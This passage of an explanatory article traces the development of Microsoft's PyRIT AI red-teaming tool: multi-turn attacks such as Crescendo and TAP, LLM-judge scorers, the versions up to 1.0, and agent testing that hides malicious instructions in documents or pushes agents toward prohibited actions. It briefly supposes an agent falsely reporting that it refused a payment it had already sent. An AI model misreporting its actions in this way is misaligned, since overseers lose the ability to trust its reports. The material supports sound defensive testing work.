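The new names are easier to remember. More importantly, a tester can usually replace one attack with another without rewriting the test. If Crescendo fails against a chatbot, she can try TAP with the same objective, target and scorer. She can also compare the results more fairly, because fewer other things have changed. Developers can write shared functions once.

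Lundeen did not make all these changes. The project's release notes, Microsoft's *Releases*, credit the account "jsong468" with changing Crescendo's "rounds" to "turns". They credit "rlundeen2" with reworking Crescendo and its scoring, turning PAIR into a special case of TAP, and submitting the December post.

The account "rlundeen2" is almost certainly Rich Lundeen's, because it submitted both the December post and the January 2025 post about bug hunting, and both carry his name.

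### PyRIT for bug hunters

In early December 2024, Lundeen also presented PyRIT in his Zero Day Quest talk with "Ram" and "Martin", to people who look for flaws in Microsoft's products for rewards. Martin is probably Martin Pouliot, a co-author of the PyRIT paper, but no known source confirms either surname.

According to Lundeen, the talk explained which AI bugs Microsoft would pay for, went through one example in detail and demonstrated how to find such bugs with PyRIT. It was aimed at bug hunters rather than Microsoft's own testers. A bug hunter has to find a flaw from outside and persuade the company that it is real, so PyRIT's stored record of a test could be useful as evidence. It is unclear whether anyone who attended later found a bug with the tool.

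### Models that were not quite compatible

Lundeen's next known post was about a more basic problem. Many AI companies let programs call their models in OpenAI's format, so a tool built for OpenAI's models should work with theirs. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model in early 2025, the AI Red Team wanted to test it with PyRIT. The model was supposedly compatible, but PyRIT did not work with it.

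Lundeen (2025), in *A More Generalized OpenAIChatTarget*, traced the trouble to several small differences:

- Hosting services expected the access key in different parts of a request. PyRIT often put it in the wrong place, so he made it send the key in both.
- PyRIT sent optional settings that some models rejected. The update left most of them out unless the user asked for them.
- PyRIT used a message format designed for both text and images. OpenAI's models accepted it for plain text, but some others did not. The update used a simpler format for a single text message.
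- PyRIT built some web addresses from several pieces of information, following an older Microsoft convention. Users now had to give the full address, and they no longer needed a key for a model running on their own computer.

The message format caused the most worrying failure. On one service, DeepSeek's model returned an error, so the tester could see that something was wrong. On OpenRouter, the model accepted the request and replied with nonsense. An automatic scorer could count that reply as a successful defence, even though the model had never properly received the attack.

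In 2013 Lundeen had criticised web frameworks for being designed as if every site used their default login session. PyRIT's defaults were similarly designed as if every compatible service behaved like OpenAI's or Microsoft's. He and his colleagues responded partly by testing more widely, and the post shows an automated check that connects to 14 model endpoints, including services from Groq and OpenRouter and a model running locally.

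The update also let the project remove its separate connectors for Groq and Ollama, because the general one now worked with both. This meant less code to maintain, but users had to change their existing settings, which Lundeen warned them about in the post.

### Judging the replies

PyRIT's first scorers looked for particular text, such as a password or the word "Sorry". They were predictable and needed little computing power but could not assess more complicated replies, so the developers began to use language models as judges.

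In *Scoring Scorers*, Song (2026) says these judges sometimes flagged replies that were off topic or merely sounded dangerous, and missed harmful material among disclaimers and polite words. In a multi-turn test, a false report of success ends the attack before it has found anything. If the judge misses a real success, the attack continues and the tester may never learn that it worked.

Lundeen worked on scoring from early in the project. The release notes credit him with standardising how PyRIT represents scores, storing them in the database and adjusting one scorer to reduce false positives. He also added a scorer that lets a person decide the score, and another that detects refusals. He later added one that combines several true-or-false judgments into a single result.

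To check how good the scorers were, members of the AI Red Team and outside experts spent months collecting and grading several hundred pairs of prompts and replies. For some pairs, they judged whether the attack met its objective. For others, they rated how harmful the reply was, usually on a five-point scale. PyRIT can now run a scorer on these examples and measure its agreement with the human grades.

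Each result applies to a specific combination of scorer, model and instructions. Changing any of these can change the accuracy, so PyRIT gives each meaningfully different combination its own identifier and stores its results separately. The release notes credit the first version of this evaluation system to "jsong468", probably Justin Song's account. Users can also test a new scorer on the same examples, but good results would not guarantee accuracy on subjects the examples don't cover.

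The errors Song describes support Microsoft's position, stated at the first release, that PyRIT does not replace manual red teaming.

### From 0.10 to 1.0

Version 0.10 changed PyRIT much more than Lundeen's common interface had. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, developers rewrote large parts of the package to give attacks a better structure, replacing the "orchestrators", which had run tests from start to finish, with a system built around attacks. *Releases* credits the account "bashirpartovi" with the main change and with converting several of the individual attacks.

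Lundeen also contributed to this restructuring. He had said in a December 2024 post that the next step would be to rework single-turn tests. He did that, and he made PyRIT store the overall result of each attack in its database. New classes replaced the ones he had described in the post, but the terms "objective" and "adversarial_chat" remained, as did the idea of a shared result.

The new version also separated objectives from prompts, which PyRIT had previously stored in the same way. If the objective is to make a chatbot tell an offensive joke, there are many possible prompts, some of which may disguise the purpose. Keeping the two apart lets a scorer judge the reply against what the tester wanted, even if the prompt doesn't make that clear.

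Some of Lundeen's compatibility work didn't last as long. PyRIT 0.10 switched to OpenAI's own software library for building requests and changed the address format again. For models on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, it no longer accepted the long addresses that his March 2025 update had required.

Frequent changes like these are a nuisance for anyone who has built tests on the tool. Microsoft's *release process* allows anything to change before version 1.0, which it defines as the first "stable" release. Developers normally keep an outdated feature for two more minor versions before removing it. Before each release, they also update the scorers' accuracy results and check that the changes haven't broken partner teams' work.

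Version 1.0 of PyRIT came out in July 2026, according to Rubin Lake's *PyRIT Assess*, a consultancy's review of the tool. That release removed older interfaces. The package index PyPI now lists version 1.2.1, which includes a command-line scanner for repeatable tests, a graphical interface called CoPyRIT, and the Python framework for people who want to build their own. The scanner runs "scenarios", ready-made tests that need much less programming than the early versions did. No known source names Lundeen as a contributor to version 1.0.

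### Microsoft's product and the problem of agents

Microsoft has also built PyRIT into a commercial service. On 4 April 2025 it began a public preview of its AI Red Teaming Agent, which Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) describes as integrating PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Customers can use the agent to test their own models and applications. Lundeen's work on PyRIT therefore probably reaches people who have never installed it, but there is no evidence that he worked on the service itself.

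In November 2025, Microsoft extended the service, by then in Microsoft Foundry, to agents, which are AI systems that can use tools and take actions (Microsoft, 2025). One test checks whether an agent can be made to reveal invented personal or financial details from simulated databases it can access. Another checks whether the agent does something the customer has prohibited, such as changing a password without approval. Others hide malicious instructions in documents the agent reads, or check whether it follows its assigned rules and procedures.

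For prohibited actions, the service examines the results of the agent's tool calls as well as its written replies. An agent's account of what it did may be wrong. For example, it could tell the tester that it refused to make a payment after it had already sent the money.

PyRIT on its own had trouble with this distinction. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, released on 15 June 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, examined how well the tool could test agents. The alliance worked with OWASP AI Exchange, a project on AI security. The evaluators set up PyRIT with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Azure OpenAI models and compared its abilities with the requirements in their guide to testing agents.

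The evaluators rated PyRIT's coverage of core red-teaming tasks at over 95% and its support for testing agents through prompts at 80%. It could, for example, try over several turns to persuade an agent that it had gained an administrator's powers. They rated its ability to check the whole system at only 40%, because it could not detect whether an agent had actually used a forbidden tool or stored a false memory. It also had no built-in way to test several agents working together. The percentages appear to be the evaluators' judgments rather than success rates from experiments, so the differences between them are more informative than the exact values.

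Part of the evaluation was already out of date, because it described orchestrators and the DuckDB database, which version 0.10 had replaced. Its criticism that PyRIT had too few ready-made scenarios may also be less true of later versions. But new names and a better interface would not by themselves let PyRIT observe an agent's actions. The Cloud Security Alliance's follow-up on 29 June, *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), used tool misuse as its main example of this gap. It still called PyRIT a "force multiplier" for human testers.

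The evaluators also found PyRIT difficult for beginners. A tester had to choose an attacking model and a scorer, and many established models refuse to write malicious prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention using uncensored versions of models such as GPT-4, which gives Microsoft's own team an advantage.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) proposes removing much of this work by letting testers describe their goals to an AI agent, which assembles and runs the attacks. It praises PyRIT's extensibility but groups it with tools that people must configure themselves. The paper comes from the makers of a competing product, Dreadnode, who have an interest in emphasising how hard such tools are to configure. Microsoft's service already lets customers start a test without writing code, though they must still confirm which actions their agent should never take.
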